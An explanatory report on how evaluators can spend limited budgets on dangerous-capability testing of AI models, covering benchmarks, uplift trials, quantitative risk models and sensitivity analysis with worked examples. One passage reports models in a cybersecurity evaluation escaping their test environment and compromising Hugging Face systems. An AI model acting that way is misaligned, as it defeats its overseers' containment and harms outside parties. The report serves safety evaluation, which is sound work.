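# How to spend a limited budget on dangerous-capability evaluations when the risk model is uncertain

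## What evaluators buy and which decisions it serves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or growing a pathogen. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model. So do government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside specialists like SecureBio, a biosecurity group in Massachusetts. The results inform decisions about who gets access to the model and which safeguards to apply.

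Nobody can afford all the tests worth running. Suppose a model is due for release in three weeks and the evaluator has a fixed sum to spend. The evaluator could buy more exam questions, longer trials of the model as an autonomous agent, a week of a virologist's time or a comparison group of human volunteers, and each would reduce a different uncertainty. Time is just as limited. According to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. That is too short for some of the best measurements, even if the evaluator can afford them.

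### The measurements and their prices

The simplest evaluation to buy is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions, often multiple choice, that a computer can grade. It measures what a model knows and how well it reasons about written questions, but not whether anyone could act on the answers. Automatic grading also distorts the results, because it favours what a machine can score easily over what the evaluator wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns of this in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

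Most of the cost of a question-based benchmark comes from developing the questions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The top of that range looks too low, because METR gives about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research. Running a finished set on a new model costs a fraction of that, which is the main appeal of question sets. But they become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group in June 2026, scored higher than any human specialist on all four knowledge benchmarks in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Once every new model passes a test, a pass provides little information and the test can no longer rule out a danger.

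Automated agent tasks come closer to real work. The model works through many steps using tools such as a command line and a web browser, and a program checks the result. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write code for a laboratory robot, design DNA fragments for assembly, and disguise a DNA sequence from the screening software that suppliers use. These tasks measure whether a model can complete a job with many steps, but they leave out everything that happens away from the computer.

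The main expense here is running the evaluation, which depends on the length of each run and the price of the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices from a few cents to $2,829 for one pass through an agent benchmark, and about $9,500 for a pass through PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The choice of model alone can change the cost greatly. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, cost $43 to run on the cheapest model and $3,272 on the most expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one software-engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Repeated runs multiply these costs. Hugging Face estimates that testing nine models on nine benchmarks costs about $40,000 with one run of each and $320,000 with eight. Evaluators therefore run the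 most realistic tests only a few times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports just five runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Expert red-teaming means paying specialists to spend hours trying to extract dangerous help from the model and judging what they get. It can pick up qualities that have no answer key, such as strategic judgement or a mistake that only a virologist would notice. But it has no comparison group, and the panels are so small that one person's opinion matters a good deal. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document that accompanies the model's release) describes a scale for the model's helpfulness from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading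 expert). Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

Published prices for red-teaming are hard to find, but the cost must depend on how many hours of scarce experts' time it takes. A related exercise in the same system card paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models for 16 hours, and independent experts then graded the plans. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's verdict on novel chemical and biological weapons rests mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming.

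To interpret a model's score, evaluators buy a human baseline by paying people to attempt the same tasks under similar conditions. Liu and colleagues paid qualified biologists $200 for each task finished, with a limit of five hours, and collected 175 hours of work. The experts' mean scores lay between 0.20 and 0.33 on the three tasks, so a model that scores 0.5 is above the experts' average, though its score might look mediocre in isolation. The fees for the 34 attempts behind those averages would come to about $6,800, which is cheap. Baselines for harder work cost more. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, put at least two on each task, and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began. METR spent over $150,000 on baselines for its study of how long a task AI systems can complete, according to one of the study's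 authors, who was replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contributor complained that participants could drop tasks on which they were stuck, that most stopped at eight hours, and that METR averaged only the successful attempts, so the hardest tasks probably look shorter than they are.

Evaluators need an uplift trial to measure what people and a model achieve together, because separate scores for each don't show this. Uplift is the change in what a person or group can achieve when they have the AI system. The largest biological trial randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with AI models or a group with only the internet for eight weeks of laboratory work. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, plus more than a year's work by a team of four. Because assignment was random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from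 the AI. But the result applies only to novices and the models available that summer, and developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a smaller trial by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the drafts. This trial was far quicker, but it measured written plans instead of laboratory work.

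Cost rises with realism less consistently than this order suggests. LAB-Bench cost a million dollars more than the uplift trial. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a second AI model to a trial that is already recruiting is fairly cheap. Still, $1.9 million would pay for about 200 full passes through PaperBench, and an evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide which would teach them more.

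The last kind of evidence is data on real incidents and near-misses. SecureBio ranks it above even uplift trials, but cautions that investigators would struggle to prove that an attacker could not have managed without AI. Evaluators cannot order an incident, but they can pay for logging, monitoring and investigation so that any incident yields evidence. Cyber incidents have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours. Evaluators don't have to argue that such evidence is realistic, but they get it only after the harm.

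### Decisions and thresholds

A test result matters to the extent that somebody acts on it, usually by releasing the model, restricting who can use it, adding safeguards, or holding off and testing further. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) advises evaluators to name the decision before designing the test, because the decision determines which threats are relevant and how dangerous a capability must be to count.

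A capability threshold links an evaluation result to an action by fixing in advance the level of ability at which the developer must respond in some way. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that evaluators can measure without great difficulty, that correspond closely to the threat, and that experts can agree a model has or has not crossed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, similarly ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

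Anthropic, for example, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop something new. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about CB-1. It treats its recent models as having crossed that threshold and applies the matching protections, including automatic filters and controls on who may bypass them. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but still restricted access to risky biology. It therefore released the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with more blocked, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1.

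If a developer has already put the safeguards in place, paying for a more precise estimate of whether the model crosses the threshold may not change any decision. Similarly, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for some models that do not push the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

EU rules also affect this chain. Anthropic includes CB-1 and CB-2 in both its voluntary policy and the framework it uses to comply with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. A cheap test whose results don't carry over to real conditions may fall short of the code even if it fits the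 budget.

Missing a dangerous capability could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm holds back a useful product and erodes trust in the next warning. How much evidence a developer needs before release also depends on whether it can reverse the decision. METR points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial turns out badly, so releasing now and testing further may be tolerable. If nobody can roll back the release, the developer needs the evidence beforehand.

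### Reading a score

In an invented example, an agent attempts a set of break-in tasks in 100 independent runs and succeeds in 60, so its estimated success rate is 0.60. The standard error is the typical distance, due to sampling, between an estimate and the true value. For a success rate p over n runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.049.

The normal approximation assumes that the estimate's error follows a bell curve, so a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For this agent, the interval runs from 0.504 to 0.696. If the developer's threshold were a 50% success rate, the low end of the interval would barely clear it. Four times as many runs with the same success rate would halve the standard error, narrowing the interval to 0.552 to 0.648.

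Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.6 and the evaluator repeats the whole experiment many times. The interval contains 0.6 whenever the count of successes is between 51 and 69, which happens about 94.8% of the time. This is close to the intended 95%. The approximation works well here because the runs are independent and include plenty of both successes and failures.

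An evaluator usually knows something before the first run. The prior is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible success rates before seeing the data, and the posterior is the updated set afterward. If she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, her posterior has a mean of 61/102, or 0.598, and her result is almost the same as the one from the normal approximation. If results from earlier models had given her a prior worth ten runs with two successes, the mean would be 62/110, or 0.564. With 600 successes in 1,000 runs, that second prior would hardly matter, because the mean would be 0.596.

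### Three sources of error

The standard error measures only sampling error, the chance variation in which runs succeed. Two other errors can be larger, and the confidence interval includes neither.

Weak elicitation biases results, usually towards underestimating the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, suitable tools, enough computing power and the removal of refusals. In *ABC-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models refused every attempt at the DNA-screening task. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have recorded a capability of zero, even though the models had only declined to try. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a twentyfold larger token budget raises the estimated length of cyber task that frontier models can handle from about 2 hours to 14. Bias can also run the other way, because prompts tuned too closely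 to one test can inflate a score.

Extending the invented example shows how little extra runs help. Suppose the agent would succeed 75% of the time with good tools but only 60% of the time with the evaluator's poor set-up, a bias of 0.15. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error, which is 0.158 with 100 runs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.005, but the total error is still 0.150. The evaluator has paid a hundred times as much for a narrow interval around the wrong number, and should have spent some of that money on better tools.

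The remaining error is the gap between the test and real harm. CSIS says evaluations should measure how much closer a capability moves a particular actor towards a specified harmful outcome, and an attacker also needs materials, access and patience, which no test score measures. A test can understate or overstate what a model can do in practice. When Liu and colleagues moved the robot task from simulation to a real laboratory, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. That was a better rate than in simulation, perhaps because a human assistant kept returning error messages until each script ran. In the 2025 uplift trial, by contrast, models that had beaten virologists on written tests gave novices no significant advantage in completing the full set of core laboratory tasks. Even that trial may have understated how much the models could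 help. METR notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong, and a more practised user could have got more from the same models.

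## How a risk model turns test results into an estimate of harm

An evaluator can know a model's score exactly and still not know how much harm to expect. Suppose an attack has two stages, and attackers without AI succeed at the first 90% of the time and at the second 5% of the time. A model that made success at the first stage certain would increase successful attacks by about 11%, while one that raised the success rate at the second stage from 5% to 10% would double them. Testing for help with the second stage could therefore change the estimate of harm far more than testing for help with the first, even if both tests cost the same and give equally precise scores.

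To compare tests in this way, the evaluator needs a risk model, a formula or network that turns estimates of attempts, success and damage into an estimate of harm. Its uncertain inputs are called parameters. In December 2025, SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, published a detailed method for building such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps: choosing scenarios, breaking them into parts, estimating the risk without AI, picking indicators of what an AI system can do, estimating uplift from those indicators, and combining the estimates by simulation.

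### Scenarios, attack steps and a baseline

Evaluators can't model every way AI might contribute to harm, so they start by choosing scenarios. SaferAI describes a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, its lists of actors, targets and vectors give 560 combinations. The team discards unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and prefers those with a historical record. This preference favours familiar attacks, so the model could miss a kind of attack that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they look only 12 months ahead and expect novel attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk in that time.

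The evaluator then breaks each scenario into four factors and multiplies them:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Estimating the number of actors separately from the number of attempts is useful because AI could draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, or let existing attackers work faster.

An attack usually takes several steps. If the attacker must complete all of them, the AND rule multiplies their probabilities: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. If any of several independent routes is enough, the OR rule gives the chance that at least one works: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where each p is the chance that a route works. SaferAI also has a CHOICE rule for an attacker who must commit to one route.

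In an invented example, an attacker can enter a company's network through a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or through unpatched software, which works 20% of the time. The OR rule gives a chance of entry of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. The attacker must then complete three more steps, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45, so the whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If AI raised the phishing success rate to 50%, the chance of entry would rise to 0.60 and the overall chance to 2.7%. The phishing success rate would rise by two-thirds but the overall chance by only 36%, because some of the additional attacks that got in through phishing would have got in through unpatched software anyway. The same proportional improvement in any one of the later steps would raise the overall chance by two-thirds.

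Analysts have to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, and they show where an attacker gets stuck. But experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so the combined estimate may not correspond to any attack that could really happen. Estimating more steps also takes more work.

The next step is to estimate a baseline, which covers the same factors for attackers who don't use AI. SaferAI bases its estimates on historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and asks a specialist to review them. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and no reviewer can replace missing data. Attackers publish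 very little, usually about attacks that worked, and calculating a success rate requires data on failures too.

### Indicators, experts and simulation

Hardly any data connect AI use directly to the parameters of real attacks, so evaluators look for indicators, which are measurements of the AI system that give indirect evidence about a parameter. Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive indicators, but they use benchmarks because these are cheaper and stay useful for longer. A benchmark qualifies if the best models still score well below the maximum, researchers accept it as a meaningful measure, and its tasks resemble the relevant step in the attack. They also rank the tasks by difficulty and use the hardest one a model can solve as an indicator of its overall ability.

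SaferAI asks specialists to link benchmark scores to a parameter of the risk model. For each of about five tasks, the specialists suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten, then estimate the parameter's value for attackers who have that system. Their estimates form a rough curve from test performance to the parameter, and the evaluator can interpolate between the points.

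Researchers call this expert elicitation. SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them. For each parameter, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. This format is meant to curb overconfidence. Completing one risk model this way takes up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare combination of skills. An evaluator with a fixed budget should count this work as an expense that competes with the tests for funding.

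The last step, Monte Carlo propagation, carries the experts' uncertainty through to the estimate of harm. The team fits a distribution to each expert's answers. It uses a beta distribution for probabilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and a related distribution, PERT, for quantities such as attempts or dollars. The mean of a PERT distribution is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m is the most likely value and b is the highest. If the fitted values were 5, 20 and 80 attempts, the mean would be 27.5, well above the most likely value.

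A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, applies the AND and OR rules, multiplies the factors and records the harm. It repeats this many times. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves the links between that expert's beliefs, such as a tendency to be pessimistic about everything. The evaluator can use the results to estimate the probability that expected yearly damage exceeds any chosen amount. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the parameters, but not chance variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates risks with fat tails and simplifies how the factors depend on each other.

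### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in target size, which lets the researchers look for signs that AI helps attackers take on larger victims.

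The indicators were two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither benchmark covers social engineering, the manipulation of people, which some of the scenarios depend on. For the steps that involve it, the experts had to guess from a model's technical skill how well it would deceive somebody.

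SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. SaferAI asked each expert for 50 sets of estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, and ran two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

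The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, so it could compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70% lower, the estimate of harm is 91% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. There is no record of the true values, so it is unclear which group was closer.

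The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and were less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. Measuring a parameter is more useful when it is more uncertain, so if the simulated experts are overconfident, the model will underestimate how useful further testing is.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, it was lower. Some of that fall came from the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Some also seems to be an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced the lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean.

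Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think comparing scenarios and factors can help to set priorities. Choosing tests is closer to setting priorities, since an evaluator can rank uncertainties without trusting any dollar figure. But for eight of the nine scenarios, the ranking would depend on the simulated experts.

### The same formula in biology

Analysts have tried similar calculations for biological weapons, where they have far less evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that all frontier developers could share. For biology, it multiplies the number of attacks per year, the probability that an attacker completes every stage, and the casualties per successful attack. The stages are planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading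 detection.

AI has so far helped most with information, and some long-form questions about planning an attack are now too easy to distinguish between models. Under the AND rule, this help may add little to the overall risk while the physical stages remain very hard. But an attacker may have several ways to acquire or deliver a pathogen, so those stages need the OR rule, and modelling only one route for each would understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to make the physical stages easier.

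Anterola and colleagues do not give a numerical estimate of biological risk. A cyber analyst can check estimates against breach reports, but the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era is effectively zero, so a biological estimate can't be checked in the same way. They instead describe the threshold they would like to have. It would apply when the simulated increase in the probability of success passed a ratio fixed in advance, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, and when that increase came mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery. Experts have not yet produced the estimates this threshold needs. The unfinished model can already help evaluators decide what to measure, because it shows the stages where a result would matter more than another written test of planning.

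An evaluator can also estimate what a test result would imply about harm before running the test. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti, does this using historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. Righetti supposes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. An evaluator who makes such an estimate before paying for an uplift trial might find that even a large uplift would barely change the estimate of harm.

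### From benchmark score to parameter

The weakest step in SaferAI's method is asking experts to translate a benchmark score into a parameter value. The team had tried this on a single parameter in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely criminals who had already got into a large company by phishing were to then develop and deploy malware successfully. The experts received a baseline of 25% without AI and considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. The experts put the probability at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve essentially all of Cybench.

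That last range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that interpreted the same evidence differently. On the fourth task, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. The more worried group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The more sceptical group replied that the puzzles are isolated problems, whereas writing real malware involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a language model well for this.

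The percentages deserve little weight because the panel was tiny and had only 15 minutes per task, but the disagreement deserves more because both sides had a sensible reason. In a risk model, raising this probability from 33% to 60% would nearly double the estimated harm. Running Cybench again would not help an evaluator choose between the two estimates, since both groups already agreed on what the hypothetical model could solve. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap and conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't close it. They recommend uplift studies, which measure the attack step more directly, and research into why experts disagree about what a test shows.

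SaferAI defends the mapping on the grounds that nothing better is available for many of the parameters. No verifiable data link a benchmark score to a change in, say, the number of attackers. Uplift studies would be preferable, but they are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, nobody can run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets. Uplift studies can also test only existing systems, while experts can estimate the effect of a hypothetical system that solves harder tasks. Murray and colleagues add that the nuclear industry also relies on expert elicitation, and that publishing the numbers lets critics find exactly where they disagree.

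This is a good argument for eliciting the mapping, but neither it nor the method's use in other industries shows that the mapping is accurate. A successful prediction would be a better defence, and SaferAI suggests some ways to get one. It wants to register forecasts before cyber uplift studies report their results. One of its models implies that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks combining data theft with encryption once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Threat-intelligence firms should be able to see an increase that large. Attributing the increase to AI would be harder, because AI systems and attackers' habits are changing at the same time.

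The curve also can't be used to look ahead once models pass the hardest task on the benchmark, because it assigns the same parameter to every model beyond that point, however much more capable the next one is. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93%. For cyber risk, they turned to a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A full simulated attack leaves experts less to infer than a set of puzzles does, but Anterola and colleagues caution that it isn't a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

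### A worked example

The following invented risk model is small enough to work through by hand. Let R = N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts per year by all attackers combined, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the damage from a successful attack. Each parameter has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The log standard deviation measures that curve's width. The parameters are independent, so an evaluator who learned one would learn nothing about the others.

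| Parameter | Median | Log standard deviation | Central 68% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 20 | 0.5 | 12 to 33 | 22.7 |
| p, probability of success | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.007 to 0.054 | 0.033 |
| H, damage per success | $50M | 1.2 | $15M to $166M | $103M |

A lognormal can in principle exceed 1, which a probability cannot, but for p the chance of this is only about 1 in 22,000.

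One Monte Carlo draw might give 31 attempts, a success probability of 0.009 and damage of $120 million, making R about $33 million. The evaluator can skip the simulation with these distributions because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which makes R lognormal too. Its median is the product of the three medians, 20 × 0.02 × $50 million = $20 million. The log variances sum to 0.25 + 1.00 + 1.44 = 2.69, so R's log standard deviation is 1.64.

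The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e raised to half the log variance. Here that is $20 million × e^1.345, or about $77 million, nearly four times the median. The mean is higher because the uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios but not in dollars. R is as likely to be more than five times its median as less than a fifth of it, but those two values, $100 million and $4 million, average $52 million. The rare large values raise the mean so much that R has only about a 21% chance of exceeding it.

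Multiplying the three medians would therefore underestimate the expected harm by a factor of almost four. Multiplying experts' most likely values causes a similar problem, so Murray and colleagues fit whole distributions before combining the estimates.

R is also an average over many possible years, so it doesn't forecast the damage in any one of them. If N and p were at their medians, there would be 20 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and about two years out of three would have no successful attack.

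The agent's 60 successes in 100 break-in runs affect this model only through p, which is far below 0.60 because it covers a whole attack on a defended target. If the evaluator's mapping from test scores to p led her to double the median of p to 0.04, with the same relative spread, the median of R would rise to $40 million and the mean to about $154 million. If she instead paid for another 300 runs and again found a 60% success rate, the median and mean of R would barely change, because most of her uncertainty about p would come from the mapping.

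## Sensitivity analysis and which parameter matters most

The evaluator in the worked example is unsure about the number of attempts N, the probability of success p and the damage per success H, and she may only have the budget to study one of them. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each parameter's uncertainty contributes to uncertainty in the result, here the expected yearly harm R = N × p × H. Murray and colleagues propose using it to decide where further risk assessment would help most. Analysts can choose from several methods of sensitivity analysis, which can give very different results for the same model.

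### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest way to test sensitivity is to change one parameter, hold the others fixed, and see how far the result moves. For a very small change, the movement per unit of change is the partial derivative. With the other parameters at their medians, ∂R/∂N is p × H, or $1 million per extra attempt, and ∂R/∂p is N × H, or $10 million per percentage point. The evaluator can't compare these numbers, because attempts and percentage points are different units.

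Analysts avoid this problem by normalising the derivative, so that it gives the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the parameter. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa, 2025) uses such coefficients for models of chemical reactions, and also raises each parameter by 20% in turn. In the worked example, raising any of the three parameters by 20% raises R by exactly 20%. The normalised derivatives are all 1, so by this measure the parameters are equally important. But derivatives leave out how uncertain each parameter is, and the evaluator's 68% range puts N within a factor of 1.6 of its median and H only within a factor of 3.3.

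A better version moves each parameter across its plausible range, here the 68% range, while keeping the others at their medians. N then moves R between $12 million and $33 million, p between $7 million and $54 million, and H between $6 million and $66 million. The order is now sensible, but this method never sets two parameters high at once. Adding the three separate increases to the median of R gives $114 million, whereas R is $298 million when all three parameters are at the top of their ranges, because the parameters multiply. The effect of each parameter therefore depends on the others. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.054 adds $34 million when the damage is at its median, but only about $10 million when the damage is at the bottom of its range.

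This weakness is well known, but changing one parameter at a time remains common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of highly cited papers, found that 34% of the analyses used this method and 41% used global methods, which vary all the parameters together. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) recommends the global approach for the kind of network SaferAI builds.

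### Sobol indices

Sobol indices are the most widely used global measure. They divide up the variance of the result, and they come in two kinds. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the evaluator could expect to remove by learning one parameter exactly:

Sᵢ = Var(E[R | Xᵢ]) / Var(R)

The first-order index for H measures how much the average of R, taken over N and p, varies across the possible values of H. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) recommends this index for finding the single parameter whose true value, once known, would most reduce the variance of R.

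The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if she learned every parameter except this one:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[R | all parameters except Xᵢ]) / Var(R)

A parameter's total index includes its own effect and all its interactions with the other parameters. If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, the parameter matters mainly through those interactions.

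Analysts usually estimate both indices by a sampling procedure called pick-freeze. The evaluator draws two sets of values, A and B. Suppose A has 31 attempts, a success probability of 0.009 and damage of $120 million, and B has 14 attempts, a probability of 0.05 and damage of $40 million. R is about $33 million for A and $28 million for B. She makes a mixed set with N and p from A and H from B, which gives an R of about $11 million. The mixed set and B share only H, so over many repetitions any covariance between their values of R must come from H. Dividing that covariance by the variance of R gives the first-order index. The mixed set and A differ only in H, so half the average squared difference between their values of R, divided by the variance of R, gives the total index.

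*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that this takes (k + 2)n calculations of the result for k parameters and n repetitions. Three parameters and 10,000 repetitions would need 50,000 calculations, which is trivial for a formula this short. For slow models, analysts often fit a fast approximation first. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) did this for a model of a material's strength under load in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. An approximation built from 1,000 calculations gave about the same indices as two million calculations of the model itself.

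The standard sampling estimators are poor at measuring small indices. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) describes a variant with four sets of inputs that works better for indices below about 0.1. The standard estimators also assume that the parameters are independent, so they give wrong answers when, for instance, more criminals attack because success is more likely. In the worked example, a few very large values of R dominate its variance, so the evaluator would need over five million draws to estimate that variance with a standard error of 10%.

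Fortunately, she can calculate the indices exactly, because the parameters are independent and lognormal. If vᵢ is a parameter's log variance and V is the sum of the three, then

Sᵢ = (e^vᵢ − 1) / (e^V − 1) and Tᵢ = (1 − e^−vᵢ) / (1 − e^−V)

With log variances of 0.25, 1.00 and 1.44, V is 2.69. The table gives the results, each parameter's share of the log variance, and Borgonovo's delta, another sensitivity measure.

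| Parameter | Share of log variance | First-order index, in dollars | Total index, in dollars | Borgonovo's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 9% | 2% | 24% | 0.10 |
| p, probability of success | 37% | 13% | 68% | 0.24 |
| H, damage per success | 54% | 23% | 82% | 0.32 |

The first-order indices in dollars add up to 38%. Interactions account for the other 62% of the variance, including 40% from the interaction between p and H alone. Total harm stays low if almost no attack succeeds (low p) or if each success does little damage (low H), so much of the variance comes from cases in which both are high. The total indices add up to 174% because each interaction counts towards every parameter involved in it.

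On the log scale the variances add, so there are no interactions. The first-order and total indices therefore both equal the shares in the second column.

Learning p would reduce the variance of R in dollars by an average of 13%, even though p accounts for over a third of the variance on the log scale. There is about a one-in-seven chance that learning p would make R more uncertain in dollars, which would happen if p were above about 0.058, because a high p magnifies the remaining uncertainty about N and H. The log scale treats a rise from $1 million to $2 million as equal to one from $1 billion to $2 billion. That suits an evaluator who wants the right order of magnitude, but one who has to weigh expected losses against the cost of safeguards needs the dollar scale.

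### Comparing whole distributions

Variance is only one way to summarise uncertainty. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that Sobol indices describe how a result fluctuates around its mean, and become less suitable when the analyst cares about the median, a quantile or the tail. Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead. The evaluator plots the distribution of R with everything uncertain, then plots it again with one parameter fixed at a particular value. Half the area between the two curves is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Delta is the average of this quantity over all the values the parameter might take:

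δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |f(r) − f(r | Xᵢ)| dr]

where f(r) is the probability density of R.

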